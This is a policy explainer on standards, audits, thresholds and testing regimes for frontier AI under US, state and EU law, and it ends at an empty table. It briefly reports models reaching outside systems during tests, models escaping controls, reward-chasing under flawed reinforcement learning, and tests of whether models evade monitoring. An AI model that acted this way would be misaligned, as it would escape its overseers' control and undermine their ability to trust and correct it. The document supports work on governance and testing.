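# Standards for the safe use of advanced AI: testing, audits, incident reports, security certificates and supervised trials

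## What a standard is and how governments give it force

A standard for advanced AI is a written, checkable description of what a model, a service or the company behind it must do. It might list the dangers a company must test for before release, or set out how the company must guard its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. A standard becomes binding only when a law, a contract or a buyer requires it. Governments can bring this about in several ways, some mild and some backed by fines.

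The US federal government has so far relied mostly on voluntary pledges and executive orders. Congress had yet to pass a federal AI law in October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Three states had gone further by August 2026 and enacted safety statutes for frontier AI, according to a federal blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI (2026)). These statutes define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The European Union has had a general AI law, the AI Act, since 2024.

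### Standard, test, audit, certification and accreditation

An electric kettle is a useful example because all five things already exist for it. The standard comes from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose IEC 60335 series covers the safety of household appliances and includes a part on appliances that heat liquids. The standard limits how much current may leak to parts a person can touch, and covers what may happen if someone leaves the kettle on without water.

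A test checks one object against one clause of a standard. For example, a technician lets a sample kettle boil dry, watches for fire and records the result. The result applies only to that kettle on that day.

In an audit, an outside party checks whether a company's claims and practices match a standard, a law or the company's own policy. An audit may include tests, but it assesses the company. The kettle maker's auditor, for example, walks through the factory, takes units off the line, reads the test logs and asks what happened to the batch with the bad thermostats.

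Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that a product, service or company meets a named standard, for a stated scope and period. The UL mark on an American appliance and the German GS mark are examples. The manufacturer of a European kettle puts the CE mark on it by its own declaration, without needing an outside body to check it, so the CE mark is not certification, although it looks similar.

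Accreditation, which some laws call licensing, is official recognition that an auditor or certifier is competent and may do the work. For example, OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, keeps a list of laboratories whose certifications it accepts for electrical equipment in workplaces.

All of this applies to AI, but less neatly. A tester can ask a model for help with a dangerous pathogen and record the answer, and an auditor can read the company's files to see whether anyone acted on it. But while kettles of one type are alike and don't change after they are sold, the developer, the company that trains a model, may alter it after release. The model's behavior also depends on the tools and instructions added by the deployer, the organization that uses the system with customers, patients or staff. A certificate for an AI service therefore needs a narrower scope and a shorter life than one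 for a kettle.

Measurement is also harder for AI. Leakage current has a unit, and two laboratories with decent instruments will get the same number. Nothing comparable exists for most of the properties people want AI standards to cover. Luis Aranda, an economist at the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, told a 2026 summit that standards describe what good looks like but "don't tell you how to measure good" (White 2026, *The interplay between AI standards, regulations*).

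### Who writes standards, and how long they take

Most international standards for AI come from a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its members are national bodies, such as the British Standards Institution, and a draft goes through rounds of comment and voting before publication. ISO plans its projects to take 18, 24 or 36 months from approval, though debate usually starts earlier. The committee's best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, was published in December 2023. It covers how an organization manages its AI work and does not limit what a model may do.

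Europe has its own standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC (which handles electrical standards), and their standards can acquire a special status in EU law. In the United States the central institution is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that publishes voluntary frameworks. Congress ordered an AI risk framework from NIST in a law that took effect at the start of 2021, and NIST published it in January 2023. NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, which tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and writes guidance on testing. White reports that, with no general federal AI law to follow, US organizations rely on NIST's documents, including those from a newer initiative on AI agents, which are systems that take actions with software tools.

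David Bell of the British Standards Institution said at the same summit as Aranda that "AI is testing the system like nothing else ever has." In 2025 OpenAI alone released GPT-4.5 in February, o3 in April, GPT-5 in August, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. At that rate, it would release about 15 models while a committee on the 36-month track wrote its standard, and seven or eight while a committee on the 18-month track did.

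Drafters can try to keep standards from becoming outdated by setting requirements for a company's process rather than for the model's properties. The National Law Review argues that, in regulation generally, a requirement to have effective controls and independent testing may stay relevant longer than a rule on how to build a model. The argument is sound, but a company can follow an excellent process, document every step and still release a dangerous model, because the standard sets no results that the model must achieve.

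### The ladder of legal force

A standard has the least force when a government publishes it only as guidance. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, released a framework for its examiners on banks' use of AI. It creates no new supervisory expectations, according to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), and mostly describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. Banks will presumably study it anyway, because their examiners will have read it.

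In a stronger approach, officials gather companies and ask them to make public promises. Companies that break these promises risk their reputations, and those whose promises mislead customers can also face action under ordinary consumer protection law.

Governments are also large customers and can refuse to buy products that do not meet a standard, though such a rule applies only to companies that want the contract. The US defense authorization act of December 2025 requires the Pentagon to complete a framework by June 2027 for assessing the AI models it develops or buys. According to WilmerHale's *What The NDAA Means For AI And Cybersecurity* (2025), the framework must include performance standards, testing procedures and security requirements.

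The European Union gives some standards legal force through a "presumption of conformity". EU law states in general terms that a kettle must be safe. At the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive, the European standards bodies then write a detailed "harmonized" standard, which the Commission lists in the EU's Official Journal. If a manufacturer follows the listed standard, its kettle is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The manufacturer may prove safety some other way, but most follow the standard because the alternative takes extra work and expense. The AI Act uses the same mechanism.

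A safe harbor legally protects a company that meets a stated standard, for example by giving it a defense when an injured customer sues. It can limit what the company owes after harm has occurred, whereas the presumption of conformity concerns whether the company has obeyed the statute.

At its strongest, a standard is backed by a statute that makes compliance compulsory, though legislators seldom put the technical detail in the statute. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety plan that shows alignment with national and international standards, but makes no single standard compulsory, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. The main federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is similar. A large developer's plan would have to explain how it incorporates "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches",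 and a new Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days from enactment to issue minimum requirements. Penalties would be up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). For the biggest developers, the bill would add independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies licensed by the government to judge whether a developer reduces risk enough. Applicants for a license would propose their own benchmarks and methods, which is one way to proceed without a finished test standard.

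A government can also restrict AI models without publishing a standard. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, CNA reports, and by August it was regularly blocking frontier releases on unspecified criteria, according to ARI. Companies met officials at the White House that month to clear up the confusion. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the rules stayed private, which annoyed smaller developers. Whatever the merits of this approach in an emergency, developers can't tell what requirements to meet, and outsiders can't check whether they have met them.

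### A voluntary pledge: the White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the signatories said companies training and deploying frontier models should set up four layers of controls and audits. The bottom layer is internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. These controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and must also keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. The hacking provision followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached outside systems during tests.

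An internal team oversees the controls, checking that they work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal. An external auditor or evaluator then separately assesses the controls. The top layer is an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from everyone below and makes sure problems get fixed.

The accord had no dates, but the White House published some on December 3, after the companies met with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The commitment on board review is less firm, since the companies "will aim to have" a committee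 meet by the same January date, according to White House wording quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

The order of these dates is a little odd because the auditor arrives a month before the minimum standards do. For the first weeks it may have no settled standards to compare the company with, and the standards that follow will be the company's own. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The roadmap is the only one of the five commitments that the companies have agreed to announce, so they could meet or miss the other four without the public learning of it.

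CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that Trump called the pledge "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". The pledge is not legally binding. According to the National Law Review, the accord contains no penalties, supervising agency or government certification, and it leaves open who qualifies as an auditor, how the auditor should test and whether anyone will publish the findings. Under a similar arrangement for kettles, each manufacturer could set its own limit on leakage current, choose and pay the inspector, and keep the report private.

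There is still a case for legislation. Six leading developers have accepted in writing that outsiders should check their controls, which legislators could build on, and the text says it "may make sense to codify these steps". The task force must also give the president a report within 120 days that is to cover standards for advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

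### When the law arrives before the standard

Europe chose much heavier regulation, but the standards it depends on were delayed. The AI Act places its most detailed duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or scores credit. Legislators wrote those duties in broad terms (accuracy, record-keeping, human oversight) and counted on harmonized standards to supply the detail. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and in October 2025 they adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work, aiming to have the main texts ready by the end of 2026. White reports that some EU organizations argued in 2026 that they could not comply effectively without the promised standards. Even a finished standard gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission lists it in the Official Journal.

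The EU responded by moving the deadline. Most duties for high-risk systems were to apply from August 2, 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, in a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move the date to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already covers. Companies can confirm these dates in the consolidated text of the Act.

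General-purpose models follow a separate schedule. Their developers have had duties since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has had power to enforce them since August 2, 2026. A code of practice published in July 2025 substitutes for the missing harmonized standard. Companies sign it voluntarily and may rely on it to show compliance until a harmonized standard exists, which gives the code some of the legal benefit of a standard.

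The FRONTIER Act could have the same problem. Its minimum requirements for safety plans would be due 180 days after enactment, and the plans themselves after a year, which leaves about six months for delays. The European standards bodies' revised target is about 20 months later than the original one. An agency rule is quicker to write than a consensus standard, but a delay half that long would still leave companies with a legal duty and no official minimum to meet.

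### Laws, bills and pledges in December 2026

Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026. On November 19, Trahan released an outline of a revised version that would preserve state laws stronger than the bill. The full text has not been released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, according to Politico reporting cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Also on November 19, two Democrats and a Republican released an outline of the rival SAFE AI Act, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

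Any bill that has not passed lapses when the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and its sponsors must introduce it again. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that the new Democratic majorities will press for frontier safety rules, but describes the rules' scope and timing as uncertain under a Republican president.

| Instrument | Kind | Status in December 2026 |
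|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | State statute | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | State statute | Signed December 2025; applies from January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | State statute | Enacted by August 2026 |
| EU AI Act | EU regulation | In force in stages: general-purpose model duties since August 2025; high-risk duties from December 2027 and August 2028 under the Digital Omnibus agreement |
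| White House Accord | Voluntary pledge | Signed September 29, 2026; first deadlines December 31, 2026 and January 31, 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Federal bill | Introduced July 23, 2026; revised in outline November 19; not passed |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline of a federal bill | Published November 19, 2026 |

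## Which companies, models and uses a rule covers, and whose rule applies

Legislators have used four tests to decide whom an AI statute or bill binds: the computing power used to train a model, the developer's revenue or spending, the model's measured abilities, and how the model is used.

### Computing power

An operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication. Ten thousand chips that each manage 10^15 useful operations a second would take about 116 days to reach the 10^26 threshold in the three state laws. California's count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) after the first training run, and the FRONTIER Act's count includes any substantial modification. A developer that uses 7 × 10^25 operations on a base model, then runs two rounds of reinforcement learning at 2 × 10^25 each, crosses the threshold during the second round.

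The main advantage of a compute threshold is that developers know before training starts whether they will cross it. Both California's law and the federal bill can therefore cover a company from the moment it begins training. Chips and running time are also easy to record, whereas a benchmark score is available only after training and depends on who ran the test.

The EU's line is ten times lower, at 10^25. The AI Act places extra duties, including risk assessment and incident reporting, on developers of general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", and presumes that any model above the line has such capabilities. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the line on other evidence, such as benchmark results or number of users, and it can move the line as the technology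 changes.

### Revenue and spending

The state laws reserve their heaviest duties for frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual gross revenue (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*). An earlier version of California's bill set the threshold at $100 million, and legislators raised it in response to opponents, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

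According to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the July text of the FRONTIER Act has three tiers. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. A large developer has gross revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, measured over the preceding 36 months. It must also publish a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and undergo a yearly compliance audit. A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion, must also retain an independent verification organization.

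The spending test is meant to cover companies that spend investors' money for years before they sell much. But a company must also meet the revenue test, so a laboratory that spends $3 billion and has no product would stay in the lowest tier. Both the state laws and the bill count affiliates, so a company can't avoid the thresholds by putting its model in a subsidiary with no income. A June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have exempted developers with revenue of $50 million or less even from the basic duties, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July text dropped that exemption.

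### Anthropic's disclosure about training compute

On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. The count includes the training that follows the base model, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there guesses that Anthropic's Mythos, Fable and Opus 5.5 models exceeded 10^26 operations and that several earlier Opus models did not.

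If the guess is right, Anthropic is a large frontier developer under California's SB 53, because it has trained at least one frontier model and has far more than $500 million in revenue. It must publish a safety framework, protect employees who report dangers, and send the state its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But the framework has to cover only Anthropic's frontier models, and the assessments have to cover only "internal use of its frontier models," in the words of the California Legislature. SB 53 doesn't require the company to publish a transparency report when it releases a model below the line, or to report it if such a model escapes its controls. A developer whose models all fall below the line has no obligations under SB 53, however capable those models are.

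The FRONTIER Act would have the same gap. It would require a transparency report for each new frontier model, and it defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model. Even an independent verifier with access to all of a very large developer's records would therefore judge only the risk from its frontier models.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs can miss capable models when used alone, and that this is why an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, fell outside the rules. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers' models since June 2026. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to cover more of Anthropic's models than of most competitors', because the company believes it trains more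 efficiently. That makes the proposal harder to dismiss as self-serving, though Anthropic can't see its competitors' figures.

A lower threshold would also become outdated. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold a year, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 offsets about two years of that decline. If it falls sixfold a year, the change offsets about 15 months. Yet the July text of the FRONTIER Act authorizes the new Under Secretary of Commerce only to increase the thresholds, so lowering them would take another act of Congress. California's legislators struck from their bill the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer. They replaced it with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, which has invited public comment on the definitions. They did anticipate the problem, since *California SB 53* (2025) includes a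 finding that models "behind the frontier" may one day pose catastrophic risk and need new legislation.

A more robust fix would be to attach the duties to the company. For example, once a developer had spent $1 billion on AI, its framework and incident reports would cover every general-purpose model it trained above some low minimum. The FRONTIER Act already includes a measure of spending, so the main change would be to which models the duties cover.

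### Measured capability

Rules could also cover models based on what they can do. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss in shared safety standards. Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it hasn't seen, so a lower loss means better predictions. thezvi welcomes the idea in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* but objects that the measure ignores all later training, and that scores vary with the data and with how a developer splits text into units.

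Kaplan's reply to Pachocki compared two of OpenAI's own models. GPT-4.5 looks stronger on loss (0.876, against 0.902 for o3), but o3 scored higher on an index that combines many benchmarks (149, against 137). A cap on pretraining loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, first. Kaplan also warned that developers would shift effort to reinforcement learning, where flawed rewards can train a model to chase scores. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* lists Kaplan's preferred combination of measures, which includes benchmarks taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and tracking of how much AI speeds up AI research.

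No statute yet uses such a combination as its threshold. A proposed California ballot initiative would have let a new state commission set a capability threshold. It would have covered companies that do substantial AI research in the state, meet tests of scale and control systems above that threshold, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026). The tests of scale in the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* include a valuation above $10 billion, more than $500 million in yearly AI research spending and more than 500 AI staff. A commission could change the capability threshold without new legislation, but a developer planning a training run couldn't know in advance whether the resulting system would be covered. Compute could still serve as the early signal, with capability tests deciding which duties follow, which is close to what the EU already does.

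### Type of use

The EU's rules on high-risk systems disregard the size of the model. They apply to AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices and machinery, and to systems for listed uses in eight areas:

- biometric identification
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, including credit scoring, benefits and the sorting of emergency patients
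- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- courts and elections

A system on the list can escape if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task and doesn't profile people.

A rule based on how AI is used can cover a small model that seriously harms a job applicant, which a compute threshold would miss. It works poorly for a general model that can help someone attack a power grid, because the attacker won't declare that use. The FRONTIER Act leaves the regulation of uses almost entirely to others. Its July text preserves state rules on deployers and users, and companies that only use other firms' AI tools would face the lightest requirements, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

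### Three companies against each threshold

The three companies in this example are invented, and each does business in California, New York, Illinois and the EU.

Alder is a leading laboratory. It earns $20 billion a year, has spent $30 billion on AI development in the past 36 months, and offers three models, trained with 3 × 10^26, 8 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^25 operations.

Birch is an efficient newcomer. It earned $30 million and spent $1.2 billion over the same 36 months. Its only model took 6 × 10^25 operations and performs about as well as Alder's best.

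Cedar is a hospital group with $2 billion in yearly revenue. It trains no AI models, but it has bought access to an Alder model and uses it to sort emergency patients by urgency.

| Threshold | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws, basic duties: a model above 10^26 | Covered, for one model of three | Not covered | Not covered |
| State laws, heavier duties: also revenue above $500 million | Covered, for the same model | Not covered | Not covered: enough revenue, but no frontier model |
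| FRONTIER Act, basic tier: a model above 10^26 | Would be covered, for one model | Not covered | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act, large: also revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Would be covered | Not covered: meets only the spending test | Not covered |
| FRONTIER Act, very large: also revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Would be covered | Not covered | Not covered |
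| EU presumption for general-purpose models: above 10^25 | Covered, for all three models | Covered | Not covered |
| EU high-risk uses | Covered if it supplies a system for a listed use | Covered if it supplies a system for a listed use | Covered, once the duties start to apply |

Birch is below every American threshold, although its model is as good as the one that puts Alder above all of them. If Birch trains its next model with more than 10^26 operations, it will have to produce transparency and incident reports, but its revenue is too low for it to need a safety framework or audit.

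Cedar's duties under the AI Act depend on what it bought. If a vendor sold the system for emergency triage, Cedar is a deployer and must follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the system and keep its logs. If Cedar bought a general assistant and its own staff started using it to sort patients, the Act treats Cedar as the provider of a high-risk system, with a manufacturer's much longer list of duties. A hospital could become a provider without noticing, so it should check the vendor's stated purpose before anyone uses a tool for something new.

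### Internal use before release

A model can do harm before its developer releases it, for example by breaking out of a test or by helping to build a more dangerous successor. Under SB 53, large developers must send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of their internal-use risk assessments every three months, or on another schedule they set out in writing, according to the National Law Review. Transparency reports, however, are due only when a developer deploys a model. The FRONTIER Act's July text would require safety frameworks to cover decisions about internal use, and would let the Commerce Secretary suspend that use if a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The EU's AI Act is weaker here because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market.

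In November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked Congress for risk assessments that cover internal training and use, and for a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a more capable model to improve future ones. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, says that Anthropic itself plans to try a wait of only 14 days.

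California's government recommended independent testing through every stage of training, development and deployment, and giving the state power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that companies would report each quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share that goes to AI systems doing AI research, and the state could limit that share. Wiblin warns that the law will need a definition of AI research that companies can't avoid by relabeling the work. The law must also settle which companies it covers, because the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) promises baseline standards for "all AI developers", while Wiblin describes them as binding every large frontier company.

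### Open-weight models from abroad

A foreign laboratory can publish a model's weights for anyone to download. The FRONTIER Act would cover any developer operating in interstate or foreign commerce, and Wiblin notes that state laws can, within limits, apply to companies that do business in California but have no office there. Fines would be harder to collect from a laboratory with no American staff or assets.

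The American company that downloads the model is easier to find but usually isn't covered. Suppose a foreign laboratory trains an open model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and a firm in Chicago uses another 10^24 operations for fine-tuning that removes the model's safeguards. SB 53's definition of a frontier developer is based on the computing power the developer itself used, so under a rule like California's the firm would be at about a hundredth of the threshold. The Commission's guidelines on the AI Act have a similar gap, since they generally treat a modifier as the model's provider only if the modification took more than a third of the original training compute.

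Cheaper training makes these problems worse. According to the LessWrong thread, Anthropic's figures are bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train dangerous models. Rules on use hold up better in this respect. For example, under the EU's high-risk rules, a hospital has the same duties whether its triage model came from California or was downloaded from a foreign website.

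### Equivalence clauses

Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three state laws a de facto national standard, since their definitions and thresholds match and the developers they cover operate nationwide. But only Illinois requires yearly independent audits, starting in 2028, and the states put different agencies in charge and have different whistleblower rules.

All three states let a developer comply by meeting a federal standard that the state has designated as substantially equivalent. Illinois accepts a federal standard only if it also mandates third-party audits at least as rigorous as the state's own. The White House Accord can't satisfy that condition because its audits are pledged rather than required.

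The FRONTIER Act requires yearly audits, but of a different group of companies than Illinois does. Illinois would audit a frontier developer with $600 million in yearly revenue and $700 million in AI spending over 36 months, but the federal government would not, because the company falls short of the bill's $1 billion spending test. If Illinois accepted the federal standard as equivalent, this company might face no audit. A developer with $100 million in yearly revenue and $2 billion in AI spending would be audited under the federal bill but not in Illinois. A careful equivalence clause would therefore require comparing which companies are covered as well as what auditors do.

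### Preemption

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. The June draft would have stopped states for three years from enforcing any law that specifically regulates the development of AI models, but let them regulate what happens after deployment. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the two are hard to separate. A state law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably survive, but one that required changes to a chatbot's training might not. Saxena reports that Trahan's office said the clause would block a California law on summaries of training data and parts of another on watermarks, neither of which is about frontier safety.

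The July text of the FRONTIER Act is narrower. It bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the clause as aimed at statutes such as SB 53, but the word "new" fits them poorly because they already exist. On a plain reading, California's proposed emergency shutdown power and its cap on AI-run research fall outside these areas and could survive, though a court might disagree.

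Industry argues that companies need one rulebook. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), gave the example of state laws that require websites to verify users' ages but restrict the personal data needed to do so. He argued that such conflicts cost small businesses most and could drive services out of some states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA estimates that federal preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The argument for one rulebook is much stronger for chatbot and privacy laws than for frontier safety, where three states have copied one template and exempt small companies from the heaviest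 duties.

State legislators reply that Congress has left the work to them. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, proposed a frontier bill with the usual thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million, but it died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable". In June, Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia told a Washington panel in December. He agrees that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but wants states to keep control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud.

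Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them nationally. Courts could then resolve direct contradictions between state and federal rules as they usually do. Butler also argues that only Congress can displace state laws. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court, but Butler wrote that the president has no authority to "eliminate" them.

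Trahan's November outline moves toward Butler's position. Like Amodei's proposal, it uses floor preemption, in which the federal rule displaces only weaker state rules. Congress seems unlikely to return to a broader ban on state AI laws soon, since the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year moratorium on them, and Democrats won majorities in both houses in November 2026.

Under a floor, someone still has to decide which law is stronger, a question that Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises. This is hard for audits because neither law is stronger overall. Illinois would audit the developer with $600 million in revenue, and the FRONTIER Act would audit the one with $2 billion in spending. If courts compared whole statutes, one developer could go unaudited. If they compared the laws company by company, both would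 be audited, and each developer would have to check its revenue and spending against the two laws' thresholds every year.

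## Testing an AI system before and during use

Developers covered by a rule have to provide evidence about their models, usually by testing them. If a company reports that its model refused all 500 requests for help with a weapon, the result means little unless readers know who wrote the requests, which version of the model answered them and how hard anyone tried to get around the refusals. A testing standard settles these points in advance so that two laboratories can test the same system and get comparable results.

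### What a testing standard has to fix

The standard starts from a claim that a test could disprove, and "the model is safe" is too broad to be one. According to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, there is little expectation that anyone can certify an AI model as safe, partly because every industry uses the technology.

Narrower claims need different tests. To support a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, testers should switch off its refusals, since a model that refuses a request may still be able to fulfill it. Developers often give CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. To support a claim that a model behaves well in ordinary use, testers need the version customers use and tasks like theirs. Testing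 whether a model resists deliberate attack requires skilled attackers.

The standard must also set how much effort testers put into drawing out an ability. One success proves that a model can do something, but many failures may only mean that the testers asked badly. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave source code containing 21 known bugs to its model Claude Mythos 5 and allowed three runs at each bug. The model found 11 when it reviewed the code as an agent, and none when it steered a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program many generated inputs. When the researchers told the model which rule each program was supposed to obey, the agent's review found 20 bugs, and a method based on informal proofs found all 21. A laboratory that had tried only the fuzzer would have reported that the model couldn't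 find these bugs. So the standard should state a minimum amount of staff time and computing, the tools the model gets, and whether testers may give hints.

Someone has to keep the tasks secret, because models memorize public ones. In the same experiment, researchers asked each model about the 21 bugs without showing it the code. Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled 8 to 10 of the 10 bugs disclosed through 2024, but at most one of the 11 disclosed afterwards. Mythos 5.2, the strongest model tested, found 15 of the 21 when it reviewed the code, but only 5 of the 9 that no model had recalled.

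*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) compares a model tested on a public benchmark to a student who has already received the exam questions, and recommends using withheld questions in varied wording. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025) describes keeping a set of questions private to measure how far models have overfitted to the public ones. Even private questions can be exposed, because a laboratory that tests a model on the developer's servers has to send them there. The standard should therefore bar the developer from keeping the questions, or require that each one be retired after use.

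The standard must identify the system under test: the model's weights, the deployer's added instructions, the tools the model can use and the limits on its running time. Testers usually can't confirm that customers get the same system. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a possible remedy, a program that produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model wrote a particular reply. The proof takes roughly 72 times as much computing as the reply, too much to prove every reply. But if a checker demanded proofs for one reply in 10,000, chosen at random, the extra computing would be less than 1%. FlashProve is still a prototype, and its developers don't guarantee that the paper, the formal protocol and the running code match.

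Finally, the standard has to list the changes that trigger a retest. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law called for "clear thresholds" for re-evaluating new versions but set none, as *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) shows in a line-by-line commentary. A workable rule could match the retest to the size of the change. New weights, or a new tool that lets the model spend money or delete files, would trigger the full test. Reworded instructions would trigger a random tenth of the test, and the full test if anything failed. A new group of users would require new test tasks. Retesting after a set period, perhaps a year, would help with changes outside the system, such as someone publishing a better way to draw out a dangerous ability.

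### How many trials are enough

If a system fails each trial independently with probability p, its chance of completing n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. After such a run, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that would have given the run only a 5% chance, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, and ln 0.05 ≈ −3, so the bound is about 3/n.

The company with 500 clean refusals can therefore claim a failure rate below 0.6%, or 1 in 167. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 clean trials, which would take 2,500 hours to grade at five minutes each. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a service that answers 10 million requests a day would still fail 1,000 times a day. By the same rule, testing for a disaster that might happen once in a billion requests would take three billion trials, so repeated trials can't rule out very rare catastrophes.

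A test that allows no failures can reject a good system through bad luck. A longer test that allows one or two failures can give the same assurance and reject fewer good systems. Passing any of the three tests in the table supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that a system's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The table also shows how often a system with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would pass each test.

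| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance that a system with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
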